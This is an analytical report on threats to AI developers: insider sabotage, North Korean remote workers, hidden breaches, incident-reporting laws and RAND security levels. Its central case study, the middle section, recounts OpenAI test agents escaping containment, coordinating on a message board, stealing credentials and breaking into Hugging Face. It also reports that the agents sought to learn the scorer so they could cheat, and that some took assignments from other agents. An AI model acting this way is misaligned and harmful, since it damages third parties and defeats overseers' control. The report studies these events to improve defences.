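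ByteDance said these figures were seriously exaggerated. It said the intern had worked on its commercial technology team, not in its AI Lab, and that the incident hadn't harmed its commercial products or large language models. ByteDance had good reason to play down the damage, but when it sued the former intern in November, it also had reason to claim as much as it could support. It asked for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million), a small fraction of the rumoured loss, although it might not have bothered to claim its full costs from a student who couldn't pay them.

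Chinese media attributed the sabotage to a grievance over how the team shared its computing resources. Someone with that motive only needs to make colleagues' training jobs fail, not plant a hidden flaw that survives testing. The former intern was a capable researcher who led a paper that won a best-paper award at NeurIPS, a major AI conference, that December. But his place on the team probably mattered most, because an equally capable outsider would first have had to get in.

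### North Koreans on the payroll

In June 2025, the US Justice Department said that North Koreans using false names had obtained remote technology jobs at more than 100 American companies to raise money for their government. In one case, someone abroad used the access from such a job to open export-controlled files at a California defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment.

KnowBe4, a security-training company, hired one of these workers in 2024 as a software engineer for its internal AI team. The applicant used a stolen American identity to pass four video interviews and a background check. KnowBe4 noticed the new employee's laptop loading malware and says it cut off the machine before any data was lost.

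North Korean IT workers usually seek a salary, unlike a spy who applies to one laboratory to steal one model. Their goals can change once they are hired. The FBI warned in January 2025 that some had copied their employers' code and threatened to publish it unless the company paid. If one of them got a job with access to unreleased weights, the North Korean state would have good reason to seek the weights as well as the salary.

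RAND estimates that a state has roughly an even chance of placing a spy among job candidates. North Korea's record makes that estimate look reasonable for employers that hire remotely, although no public case involves a leading AI developer's research team. Amazon, which runs data centres for Anthropic, said in December 2025 that it had blocked more than 1,800 suspected North Korean applicants since April 2024 and that they increasingly sought AI jobs. High pay may explain their interest in AI jobs as well as espionage does.

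AI has also reduced the skill these workers need. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that some North Korean workers used Claude to pass interviews and do their jobs, and that they seemed unable to write code without it.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, the insiders were AI agents at OpenAI, which was testing several models' hacking abilities on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent tries to exploit flaws in software. OpenAI ran the tests with some safeguards switched off, in an environment meant to keep the agents off the internet. The agents got out through a software service that many of the tests shared, then broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website lets AI developers share models and datasets.

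The agents ran their own code on 41 workers (programs that process datasets) in Hugging Face's live systems, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. They took internal credentials, downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator-level access to a cluster. They went from first controlling a single worker to having broad access across several clusters in less than 13 hours. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with the public models or datasets.

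OpenAI invited staff from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI, to examine the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files through an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents, so most never took part, but nearly all of those active on the board when the attack grew joined it.

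Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the attacker's actions from a four-and-a-half-day period, according to a passage quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). That is an average of about 160 an hour, day and night, which a team of people could match only by working in shifts.

The agents attacked Hugging Face as outsiders and OpenAI as insiders. They gained full administrative control of a cluster in OpenAI's research environment and obtained tokens for the service that stores its secrets. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customer data or product availability. On the three-part rating suggested earlier, the agents had no physical reach, some existing access, and digital ability at least comparable to an OC3 group's.

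### What the agents wanted

OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand the evaluation's *scorer*, the software that decides whether an agent has passed. The investigators used AI software to tag the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and each agent could be tagged with more than one reason.

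| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The two accounts differ less than they seem to, because most of the agents had both aims. The investigators did not have time to check the tags closely, and the reasons an agent writes down may not fully explain its behaviour. OpenAI also set the investigation's scope and could remove non-public information from the published report.

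Many of the agents had tasks that appeared impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22 percent) had never been solved by any model, and OpenAI found that these made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board. The agents had already found a forbidden shortcut to the right answers, but they held back from using it because they thought the scorer would check how they had obtained them. They broke into another company partly to learn about this check, which OpenAI's scorer did not actually perform.

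None of the six human goals listed earlier fits this behaviour. The agents had no buyer, political cause or government, and they could not have spent a ransom. In the expected-gain formula, the value V came from a test score, which gave value to objects that few criminals would pay for, such as grading code. A threat model that ranks assets by price or strategic importance would have put Hugging Face's dataset service far down the list of likely targets.

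The agents' tasks are a better guide to what they might attack. For each task, a defender can ask what might help an agent pass without doing the work as intended, such as test answers, grading software, another user's login or more computing power. Most of these are in AI development infrastructure, which is where the July agents went. They didn't go after a consumer application, presumably because chat histories and customer accounts couldn't help them with ExploitGym. An agent assigned to resolve customers' complaints might find those records useful.

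Threats of punishment are unlikely to deter these agents. Some volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results might help the others. OpenAI can stop an agent by shutting it down, but there is no sign that this prospect discouraged any of them. The LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* reports that one agent refused to join after judging the activity malicious. Training more agents to respond that way may work better than threatening them.

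### Attackers, or a failure of containment

Many people would not call the agents attackers. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) calls the attack accidental in its title. OpenAI said its models had no malicious intent (Fortune, 2026), and a Hugging Face employee who helped reconstruct the break-in said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". On this view, OpenAI built a dangerous test, failed to contain it and is responsible for the damage, as a chemical company would be for a leak.

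OpenAI's own chronology supports much of this.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 May | Agents in training find and answer each other's messages on a shared service |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet, and around this time an OpenAI team notices forbidden access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alarm, but on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Staff find that someone has administrator control of the service, and take it offline |
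| 7 July | Cyber testing resumes |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's live systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in |

OpenAI had at least three chances to intervene before the break-in, so IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) treats it as a case of poor monitoring and governance. OpenAI later found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold when they ran with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT instead of those used in the test.

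If this is right, the most useful defences are for the developer to remove impossible tasks, give each agent its own narrow permissions, and have someone on call who is willing to stop an expensive test. Legal liability would also help. Punishment can't deter the agents, but a developer that has to pay for the harm they do has a reason to spend more on containing them.

OpenAI's report draws a different lesson for other organisations, which is that they should prepare for coordinated AI agents as a new kind of attacker. OpenAI has an interest in this reading because it shifts attention from its own mistakes to a problem all companies share. Still, Hugging Face had no control over OpenAI's test environment. When it detected the intrusion, it didn't know whose agents were responsible and had to remove them as it would a criminal gang. It had already replaced two of the stolen credentials when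 OpenAI called to warn it.

A threat model should therefore include AI agents even if the law holds their operator wholly responsible. Companies are responsible for much of what their employees do, but they still list employees as possible attackers. AI developers should assume that an agent may escape its test environment, and should place further, independent barriers between it and the weights. A company such as Hugging Face needs to detect attacks quickly, give each credential as little access as possible, and have a way to reach AI developers at short notice.

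Attackers may also learn to use agents that already have access. A quarter of the agents in the sample cited an assignment from another agent or a division of labour as a reason for joining, and at least one acted on a signed message without checking the signature. There is no public evidence that an outsider wrote to the message board in July, but anyone who had might have been able to direct hundreds of agents with inside access without bribing anyone.

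## Correcting the incident record for attacks that stay hidden

In July 2026, Hugging Face announced that someone had broken into its systems. Four days later, OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible. The agents had also taken control of a cluster inside OpenAI, and if they had stopped there, outsiders might never have heard about it. The public record contains only the attacks that somebody noticed and revealed, so it is a poor guide to who attacks AI companies and what they attack.

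### How attacks drop out of the record

An attack is missing from the record if the victim never noticed it, or if the people who knew about it kept quiet. The chance that it becomes public is therefore the product of two others:

chance of becoming public = chance of detection × chance of disclosure after detection

Suppose a developer notices a quarter of the thefts from its research storage and discloses 40 percent of those, so that one theft in ten becomes public. For an outage of a popular chatbot, the chances of detection and disclosure are both close to 100 percent, because users notice within minutes and the company can't hide it.

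| Attack | How the victim finds out | Who has a reason to make it public |
|---|---|---|
| Flooding a chatbot with traffic | Users complain | Users, and often the attacker |
| Bombing a data centre | At once | Almost everyone |
| Using a stolen API key | A large bill | The customer, security companies |
| Extortion | The attacker says so | The attacker, if the victim won't pay |
| Reading a user's conversations | Possibly never | The user, if they find out |
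| Slowing a training run | Engineers may blame a bug | Almost nobody |
| Copying weights or research | From access and traffic logs, if at all | Almost nobody |

An attack's visibility depends on what the attacker does as well as on the target. A drone strike on a training site is at least as public as an outage. A stranger with a stolen password can read someone's chat history unnoticed. But theft of weights and research, the main reason to break into a training cluster, is among the least visible attacks. Distillation is unusually well documented because it leaves millions of requests in the developer's logs.

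The record of weight leaks is biased in the same way. RAND cites two cases, a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. People learned about both because the files appeared online, and a spy would have no reason to post them there.

### OpenAI's 2023 breach

Early in 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their latest work. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models, according to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times article that relied on two anonymous sources. The hacker therefore stole algorithmic insights rather than model weights.

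OpenAI's executives told staff about the breach in April 2023 and also informed the board, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI’s Internal AI Details Stolen in 2023 Breach, NYT Reports* (2024). They did not tell the public, the FBI or any other law enforcement agency. The public found out in July 2024, about 15 months after the staff, because two people spoke to a newspaper.

OpenAI's executives kept the breach private partly because the hacker had taken nothing about customers or partners. A company that follows this reasoning will disclose losses from its consumer service but not from its research, regardless of how many of each occur. OpenAI's record from that spring fits this pattern. When a software bug exposed some ChatGPT subscribers' details in March 2023, the company published an explanation within days.

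OpenAI's executives also believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government. No public evidence contradicts them. But a company can't easily rule out a state on its own, and OpenAI didn't tell the FBI, whose help was the most likely to correct a mistake. After the breach, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a manager at OpenAI, wrote to the board that the company wasn't doing enough to stop China and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI later said it disagreed with many of his claims about its work.

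National security experts told RAND that most of the top-level state attacks they knew of had stayed secret. RAND adds that most advanced hacking groups operate for years before anyone discovers them, and concludes that estimates based on detected operations will be too low.

The experts gave testimony rather than a count. They were speaking about state attacks in general, and outsiders can't examine their secret cases. The experts could also describe only attacks that had been detected. Their remarks are evidence that few attacks are disclosed, but they don't show how many go undetected.

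### Correcting a count

Suppose that in one year attackers carry out 20 attacks on training infrastructure and 40 on consumer services.

| Target | Real attacks | Chance of becoming public | Expected public record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training infrastructure | 20 | 10% | 2 |
| Consumer services | 40 | 90% | 36 |

The record contains 36 attacks on consumer services and 2 on training infrastructure, a ratio of 18 to 1. To recover the real numbers, an analyst divides each recorded count by the chance that such an attack becomes public. This gives 36 ÷ 0.9 = 40 attacks on consumer services and 2 ÷ 0.1 = 20 on training infrastructure, so the true ratio is 2 to 1.

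In practice, the 10 percent is a guess. The next table keeps the record at 2 and 36 and changes only that guess.

| Assumed chance that a training attack becomes public | Estimated training attacks | Estimated consumer attacks | Consumer attacks per training attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 40 | 10 |
| 20% | 10 | 40 | 4 |
| 10% | 20 | 40 | 2 |
| 5% | 40 | 40 | 1 |
| 2% | 100 | 40 | 0.4 |

Halving the guess doubles the estimate. Experts could reasonably disagree about whether the figure is 5 or 20 percent. Consumer services would suffer four times as many attacks as training infrastructure if it is 20 percent, but the same number if it is 5 percent. The 90 percent figure matters much less, since lowering it to 80 percent would raise the estimate for consumer services only from 40 to 45.

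Luck also matters when the recorded number is small. With 20 attacks a year and a 10 percent chance of publicity for each, the record would be empty in about 12 percent of years and would contain at least four cases in about 13 percent. The same correction would give an estimate of zero attacks in the empty years and 40 or more in the years with at least four cases.

The correction doesn't work for the theft of leading developers' weights by states, because the public record has no confirmed cases and zero divided by any percentage is still zero. An analyst can instead ask how many thefts could have happened without one becoming public. If each theft independently has a 10 percent chance of becoming public, 28 thefts would all stay hidden 5 percent of the time. If each has a 50 percent chance, four thefts would all stay hidden 6 percent of the time. The counts of 28 and four are upper limits,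 not estimates of how many thefts took place.

### Reading CrowdStrike's percentages

In June 2026, the security software company CrowdStrike published a report on attacks against technology companies between April 2025 and March 2026. Three of its figures look comparable but are shares of different totals.

| Attackers | Share | Of what |
|---|---|---|
| China-linked groups | Over 58% | State-sponsored *targeted intrusions* |
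| Famous Chollima, a North Korean group | 47% | State-sponsored *hands-on operations* |
| Criminals | 65% | All hands-on operations |

In a hands-on operation, a person inside the victim's systems carries out the steps manually, according to CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026). CrowdStrike's summary of the June report doesn't explain how this differs from a targeted intrusion. The categories can't be the same, because 58 and 47 percent add up to more than 100.

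Of every 100 hands-on operations, 65 were criminal, so states carried out at most 35. Famous Chollima's 47 percent share of those 35 is about 16, which leaves at most 19 for all other state groups, including every Chinese one. By this measure, crime was far more common than Chinese spying, though one successful spy might do more damage than dozens of criminals.

The 65 percent may include some state attackers as well as criminals, because CrowdStrike's press release describes it as the share of "financially motivated attacks". That would also fit Famous Chollima, which places North Korean workers in remote jobs for their pay. But CrowdStrike normally classes criminals and states separately, so the calculation above probably interprets the figure as CrowdStrike intended.

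In the headline of its press release, CrowdStrike claims that "China Steals AI Capabilities It Can't Build". The release contains no count of AI thefts, and in its longer summary CrowdStrike says only that AI capabilities are "likely a high-value target" for Chinese groups. The report covers all kinds of technology companies, including software makers and email providers, and doesn't separate out AI training sites, so it can't show how often anyone attacks a training cluster.

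CrowdStrike's threat hunters also look for attacks in data from their customers' systems, where some attacks are easier to see than others. A North Korean employee probably works on a company laptop with security software installed, while a spy who enters through a neglected network device may avoid such software. If CrowdStrike detected 80 percent of criminal hands-on operations but only 40 percent of state ones, then every 100 detected operations, 65 criminal and 35 state, would represent about 81 criminal and 88 state operations. Criminals' share would fall from 65 to 48 percent.

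Extortion gangs add to the record themselves by naming victims on their websites to put pressure on them, whereas no spy agency publishes such a list. CrowdStrike counted 572 technology organisations named this way, compared with 16 law enforcement bodies and nine defence organisations. CrowdStrike's commercial interest is a good reason to give its numbers more weight than the headline, but it doesn't make the numbers false, and few organisations can see as much.

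### What the law requires companies to report

The table lists the main reporting rules that might apply to an AI developer or data centre in the United States and the European Union, as they stood in November 2026.

| Rule | Who must report | What they must report | Deadline | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US securities rules | Publicly traded companies | Material incidents | Four business days after judging the incident material | Yes |
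| US defence contracting rules | Cleared defence contractors | Cyber incidents that affect defence work | 72 hours | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | Access to or theft of weights that causes death or injury, and some other AI incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of the largest models | Much the same as in California | 72 hours | From January 2027 |
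| CIRCIA, a US law on critical infrastructure | Organisations in 16 sectors | Substantial incidents and ransom payments | 72 hours, or 24 hours for ransoms | Not yet |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Serious incidents, which under the code include theft of weights | Five days for a serious security breach, under the code | Since August 2025 |
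| EU's NIS2 Directive | Cloud and data-centre companies, among others | Significant incidents | 24 hours for a first warning, 72 for a fuller notice | Yes, through national laws |

No US rule now in force would clearly have required OpenAI to report its 2023 breach. The securities rule, which Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* lists among existing duties, doesn't cover private companies. The hacker also took no model weights and injured nobody.

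California's injury requirement leaves a large gap in incident reporting. According to the copy of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a developer must report unauthorised access to weights, or their theft, if it "results in death or bodily injury". A government that copies a model and quietly studies it may injure nobody, so the developer could lawfully leave the incident unreported. If a developer reports an incident, the public can't obtain the report through a records request. State officials can pass it to legislators and the governor, possibly with trade secrets removed, according to CalMatters (2025). From 2027, California will produce an annual summary without company names.

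New York nearly did better. Under the RAISE Act as the governor first signed it, developers would have had to report theft of weights, or unauthorised access to them, if it demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, according to National Law Review. Lawmakers then added California's condition about death or injury, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm Wiley. The amended act keeps the shorter deadline and sends reports to a new office in the state's financial services department, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

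CIRCIA could close more of the gap, because a substantial loss of confidentiality would be reportable even if nobody was hurt. Congress passed it in 2022, but CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, didn't send the final rule to the White House until 1 October 2026. The rule was still under review on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) expects it to take effect in early 2027 and to cover most companies in the 16 sectors, except small businesses. Information technology is one of those sectors, so large AI developers and data-centre operators would probably have to report. IAPS, an AI policy institute, has urged the government to cover AI data centres, but nobody outside the government will know whether the rule does so until the final text is published.

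In the EU, the AI Act's definition of a serious incident also centres on harm, such as death or the disruption of critical infrastructure. The code of practice also includes theft of model weights, but it is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign it. NIS2 applies to companies that sell cloud or data-centre services, so a developer that trains models in its own building may fall outside it. For the providers NIS2 does cover, the EU counts theft of trade secrets as a significant incident even if no service stops.

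Privacy law increases the imbalance in reporting between the two targets. The EU and all 50 US states require companies to report many thefts of personal data, often to the people affected. A chatbot company that loses its customers' records therefore has to tell far more people than one that loses its research.

### Evidence that would measure the gap

Reporting requirements increase disclosure but can't help with attacks that a company never notices, and they might even discourage companies from looking. IAPS proposes that AI companies and governments also share near-misses, such as an intruder whom staff stopped before they reached the model weights. Near-misses are more common and less embarrassing than thefts, and they show who is attempting theft. In November, CISA added questions about insiders and attackers' methods to its voluntary reporting form, partly to find connections between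 incidents that look unrelated.

Independent intrusion tests can measure detection directly. Suppose an outside team, with the developer's permission, makes 20 attempts to copy a decoy file, and the security staff notice 12. The estimated detection rate is 60 percent, though with so few attempts the true rate could plausibly be from 36 to 81 percent. The staff shouldn't know when the test will happen. The result will probably overstate how often the staff would detect attacks by states, which have better tools than the testers.

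Two independent lists of incidents can also be used to estimate how many are missing from both. Suppose a developer has found eight intrusions into its systems, an intelligence agency has found ten, and four appear on both lists. The agency found half of the developer's eight, so it probably finds about half of all intrusions, and the total is about 20. The two lists contain 14 between them, which leaves about six that neither has found. The estimate is too low if the same attacks are hard for both to detect, as the most skilled ones probably are.

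Court records contain details that companies would rarely volunteer, and the opposing side has had a chance to challenge them. Linwei Ding began copying Google's files in 2022, and the public learned about it when prosecutors charged him in March 2024. But a criminal trial requires a defendant the police can arrest, so court records name many more insiders than foreign intelligence officers.

### What should lower the estimate

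Anyone who wants to exaggerate a threat can appeal to hidden attacks, treating a rise in recorded attacks as more danger and a fall as a sign of stealthier attackers. CrowdStrike comes close to doing this. Its threat hunters recorded a 27 percent rise in intrusions one year and a rise of only about 4 percent the next, when they also began counting automated attacks. The company wrote that it had expected the plateau and that it didn't indicate lower risk, because attackers were investing in more complex campaigns. That may be true, but it is hard to see what result would have led CrowdStrike to report a lower risk.

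Silence is evidence too, and it is stronger for the kinds of attack that usually come to light. Suppose that an analyst thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a state stole a particular model. If such a theft had a 10 percent chance of becoming public by now, the lack of news should lower the analyst's estimate only to 47 percent. If it had a 67 percent chance, the estimate should fall to about 25 percent:

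(0.5 × 0.33) ÷ (0.5 × 0.33 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.25

An analyst who does not lower the estimate at all when no thefts are reported is assuming that such thefts never become public. If a hidden theft has a 20 percent chance of becoming public each year, about 67 percent of hidden thefts will become public within five years, so a lack of reported thefts from 2023 should lower the estimate more in 2028 than it did in 2024.

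Several other findings should lower an estimate of hidden attacks on training infrastructure:

- Testers who imitate a state's methods repeatedly fail to reach the weights, or staff catch them early.
- Investigators learn how to recognise a state group's tools, search several developers' old logs for them and find nothing.
- Someone leaks a hacking group's internal files, as happened to the Chinese contractor i-Soon in 2024, and its target lists contain no AI developers.
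- A state's companies keep paying to distil a model that the state has supposedly stolen. This is weaker evidence, since a state might not share what it steals.

Before seeing such results, an analyst should decide how much each would change the estimate. In the earlier example, the developer noticed 25 percent of thefts and disclosed 40 percent of those. If realistic tests showed that it noticed 90 percent, the chance of a theft becoming public would rise from 10 to 36 percent, and two public cases would imply about six thefts instead of 20.

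## Deciding which attackers each system must withstand

Once a developer has estimated how many attacks stay hidden, it must choose which attackers each system should withstand and which risks to accept, because it can't stop every attacker at every system. RAND's scale for this choice has five *security levels*, SL1 to SL5. Defences at each level should stop attackers of the matching grade, from amateurs (OC1) to the top-priority operations of the most capable states (OC5).

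### What each level adds and costs

The table summarises RAND's benchmarks. Each level includes everything in the levels below it.

| Level | Main additions | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Access controls, logins with a second factor, regular software updates, basic staff training | Little, since the company can buy most of it |
| SL2 | Weights only on servers, a record of every copy, guarded data centres, outside security reviews | Staff time, strict rules for remote work |
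| SL3 | Central storage for weights, few people with access, approval by more than one person, an insider programme, two independent layers of security | Researchers work with weights only through restricted software |
| SL4 | Isolated storage, limits on outgoing data built into hardware, audited devices, four independent layers | Slower research, redesigned data centres, a security team that can overrule others |
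| SL5 | A network with no outside connection for all weights not in production, supervised access for everyone, trusted suppliers only, eight independent layers | Years of development, probably with help from national security agencies |

SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. A disgruntled engineer could therefore still steal the model weights from a company that meets SL2.

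Like the extra steps in the earlier five-step theft, extra layers hinder weak attackers much more than strong ones. Going from two layers to eight cuts the success rate from 25 to 0.4 percent for an attacker with a 50 percent chance of passing each layer, but only from 81 to 43 percent for one with a 90 percent chance. Layers help less if they share a supplier or an administrator, because then they can fail together.

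RAND's experts disagreed most about measures that slow people down. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. Suppose each person with access has a 0.1 percent chance of turning against the company in a given year. With 1,000 people, the chance that at least one does so is 63 percent, and with 30 it is 3 percent. The second group has a partial answer to this risk, because restricted software can let many researchers use a model without being able to copy it.

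The experts also disagreed about limits on outgoing data. A serving machine that produces 10,000 tokens a second sends out about 40 kilobytes of text a second. If its hardware can't send data any faster, a thief would need about 289 days to copy a terabyte of weights from it. A thief who controlled 100 such machines could copy a different part from each and finish in three days, so the site also needs a limit on its total traffic. Research clusters are harder to limit because researchers have legitimate reasons to move half-trained models between sites.

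Experts disagreed more about the top two levels. Some believed that SL3 measures would already stop every attacker, while others believed that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND defines SL5 cautiously, as a system that someone could "plausibly" claim would stop most OC5 operations.

### Whom developers promise to stop

Anthropic protects its most capable models under its own standard, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which doesn't correspond to RAND's SL3. When it adopted the standard in May 2025, Anthropic described the security measures as protecting model weights against non-state attackers.

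Anthropic also narrowed the standard's scope that month. The standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but a revised footnote excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state, according to the policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026). The company called the revision minor. The standard might still cover Linwei Ding, the Google engineer whose theft a judge described as feeble, but it would not cover a more careful engineer.

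In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic plans protections at least as strong as ASL-3 for its own models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons. It advises the whole industry to have security roughly in line with SL4 for such models. It gives the same advice for models that can automate AI research, and adds that even a company's chief executive should not be able to get around the controls.

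Anthropic says it can't commit to the stricter column on its own, because if a careful developer paused, the least careful ones would set the pace. This argument concerns competition and doesn't make the models harder to steal. By its own account, the company may therefore hold models that need SL4 security while promising a lower level.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* required a "High" standard of security for models above a certain capability threshold. It described types of controls but didn't tie them to one of RAND's security levels, so outsiders couldn't tell whether OpenAI meant to stop state attackers.

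The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* used RAND's levels directly. It recommended security at roughly SL2 for models that could help substantially with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that could greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. The recommendations were for all leading developers, because protecting one company's model achieves little if thieves can easily steal a similar one from another company.

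Developers that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI set their own security goals. Each goal must cover insiders, non-state outside attackers, and any other attackers the developer expects. An earlier draft set SL3 as a minimum, but the final text dropped that requirement.

| Text | Attackers in scope | Excluded or left open | Protection beyond theft of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
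| Anthropic's own plan | Criminals, activists, corporate spies | Sophisticated insiders, states using new attack methods | Central logs of AI development, which AI checks for suspicious insiders and training |
| Anthropic's advice to the industry | Up to top-tier states and chief executives, once AI can automate research | Attackers bound by a credible safety regime | Unauthorised changes to models |
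| OpenAI, April 2025 | No stated grade | Whether states are in scope | General controls on software and access |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | OC2 to OC4, depending on the model's abilities | OC5 | None in these levels |
| EU code of practice | Non-state outsiders, insiders, others the developer expects | States, if the developer doesn't expect them | Tampering with training data, sabotage by AI models |

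None of these texts is a plan for protecting chat histories or keeping a chatbot running. Companies handle both under privacy law, customer contracts and their ordinary security programmes, so a developer could satisfy every text in the table and still protect its consumer service badly.

### Where defences stand

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were at or just below SL3. According to a Reuters story carried by the Turkish newspaper Daily Sabah, the report relied on two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify it.

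Gupta reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* that Brianna Rosen supported the claim on the record, saying the two companies were "not even fully at" SL3. Rosen is well informed, having worked on the White House's National Security Council and examined how both companies protect their models. But she is not neutral, because she is now research director at IAPS, which campaigns for stronger security at AI data centres.

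Nobody has published the assessments, so readers can't tell whether "just below SL3" means one unfinished control or no working defence against insiders. RAND also offers its benchmarks as guidance rather than certification, so no official body decides whether a company has reached a level.

Anthropic replied that it had invested significantly in protecting its weights and that the problem required continued cooperation between companies and governments. OpenAI said that protecting its models was a core priority and that it used several layers of defence, including AI, according to Politis' *Ευάλωτα σε κρατικές κυβερνοεπιθέσεις τα συστήματα της OpenAI και της Anthropic* ("OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems vulnerable to state cyberattacks"). Neither company gave a different level in its reported reply.

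Anthropic had already conceded much of this in its risk report of 14 August. It wrote that its protections did not cover sophisticated insiders or states with new chains of unreported flaws, and that no leading developer could yet stop such attackers, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the document on ai.rud.is.

The August admission makes the newspaper's rating of Anthropic more believable. RAND's SL3 covers insiders, including some with significant access, while ASL-3 excludes sophisticated insiders. A company that met ASL-3 exactly could therefore be just below SL3. The admission is much weaker evidence about OpenAI, since Anthropic can't inspect a competitor's defences.

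Anthropic listed ten controls that protect its model weights, including limits on outgoing data, approval by two people, a list of permitted programs and hourly logins for privileged cloud accounts. Some resemble RAND's SL3 or SL4 measures, but a system with a few strong controls doesn't meet a security level if another route to the weights stays open. Anthropic also redacted caveats on six of the ten without identifying which six, so outsiders can't judge how well the controls work in practice.

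It gave three reasons to expect the task to become harder:

- The company is adding computing power from several providers, and some of them have weaker security than others.
- AI is improving attackers' abilities faster than defenders are improving their systems.
- Stricter customer checks and defences against distillation make theft of the weights more attractive by comparison.

The third reason is again displacement, so a developer that tightens security on its public service should review its training site at the same time.

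The August report also describes an incident that is probably the unauthorised Mythos access Anthropic was investigating in April. That month, contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform and obtained an API key, which gave them access to Mythos Preview and other models. The models were reachable for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it and found that nobody had taken weights or customer data.

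Shortly before the newspaper's story appeared, US officials disclosed that Anthropic and OpenAI had developed software able to break some encryption standards. The NSA called the discoveries a "significant threat", though a joint statement with other officials said the risk was not immediate and widespread. A foreign agency might want the method more than the model that found it. Such a method could be short enough to email, and RAND's security levels for model weights don't cover it.

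### The case for requiring more

Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that AI developers "should frankly be required to do a lot more". RAND thanks her, among other experts, for contributing to its 2024 study.

The economic argument for a requirement is that a developer bears only part of the damage from a theft. Suppose, using invented numbers, that better security costs $2 billion and cuts the chance of losing a model's weights from 10 to 4 percent. A theft would cost the developer $10 billion and everyone else $50 billion. The improvement saves the developer $600 million on average, so the developer won't pay $2 billion for it. It saves society as a whole $3.6 billion on average, which is more than it costs. IAPS makes the same argument when it predicts that private firms will spend too little on security.

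Another reason to act early is that, according to IAPS, security features cost less to include at the start than to add later, and in some cases it becomes too late to add them. A data centre designed in 2026 without room for isolated storage may be in use for many years.

IAPS found that no security standard exists specifically for AI data centres. It proposes one that would begin with current best practice and rise in stages to a level that could stop attacks by the most capable states. NIST would develop it with the NSA, the defence and homeland security departments, and industry. Governments could then make the standard a condition of contracts and chip exports, and insurers could use it to set premiums.

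The American Security Project wants the US government to treat AI data centres as a separate critical infrastructure sector, the country's seventeenth. That would make one federal agency responsible for analysing threats to the centres and coordinating the response to attacks. No general federal rule requires private operators to check the backgrounds of staff who can enter an AI data centre. The US government's AI plan of July 2025 called for high-security data-centre standards for military and intelligence work, but nobody had produced them by June 2026.

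The American Security Project estimates that US data centres need at least $2 billion of additional cyber and physical defences by 2030, or 0.4 percent of the $500 billion it says has gone into new AI data centres. $2 billion might pay for a reasonable minimum standard, but it seems far too low for SL4, which may require operators to change how they set up data centres.

### Why SL5 is not yet practical

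RAND wrote in 2024 that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible". Some of the equipment it required didn't exist, including a secure device that could run a large model while preventing anyone from copying its weights. Researchers have since drafted a more detailed SL5 standard.

A public chatbot also conflicts with the isolation that SL5 requires. RAND allows an exception for weights in production, which leaves the hardest engineering problem unsolved.

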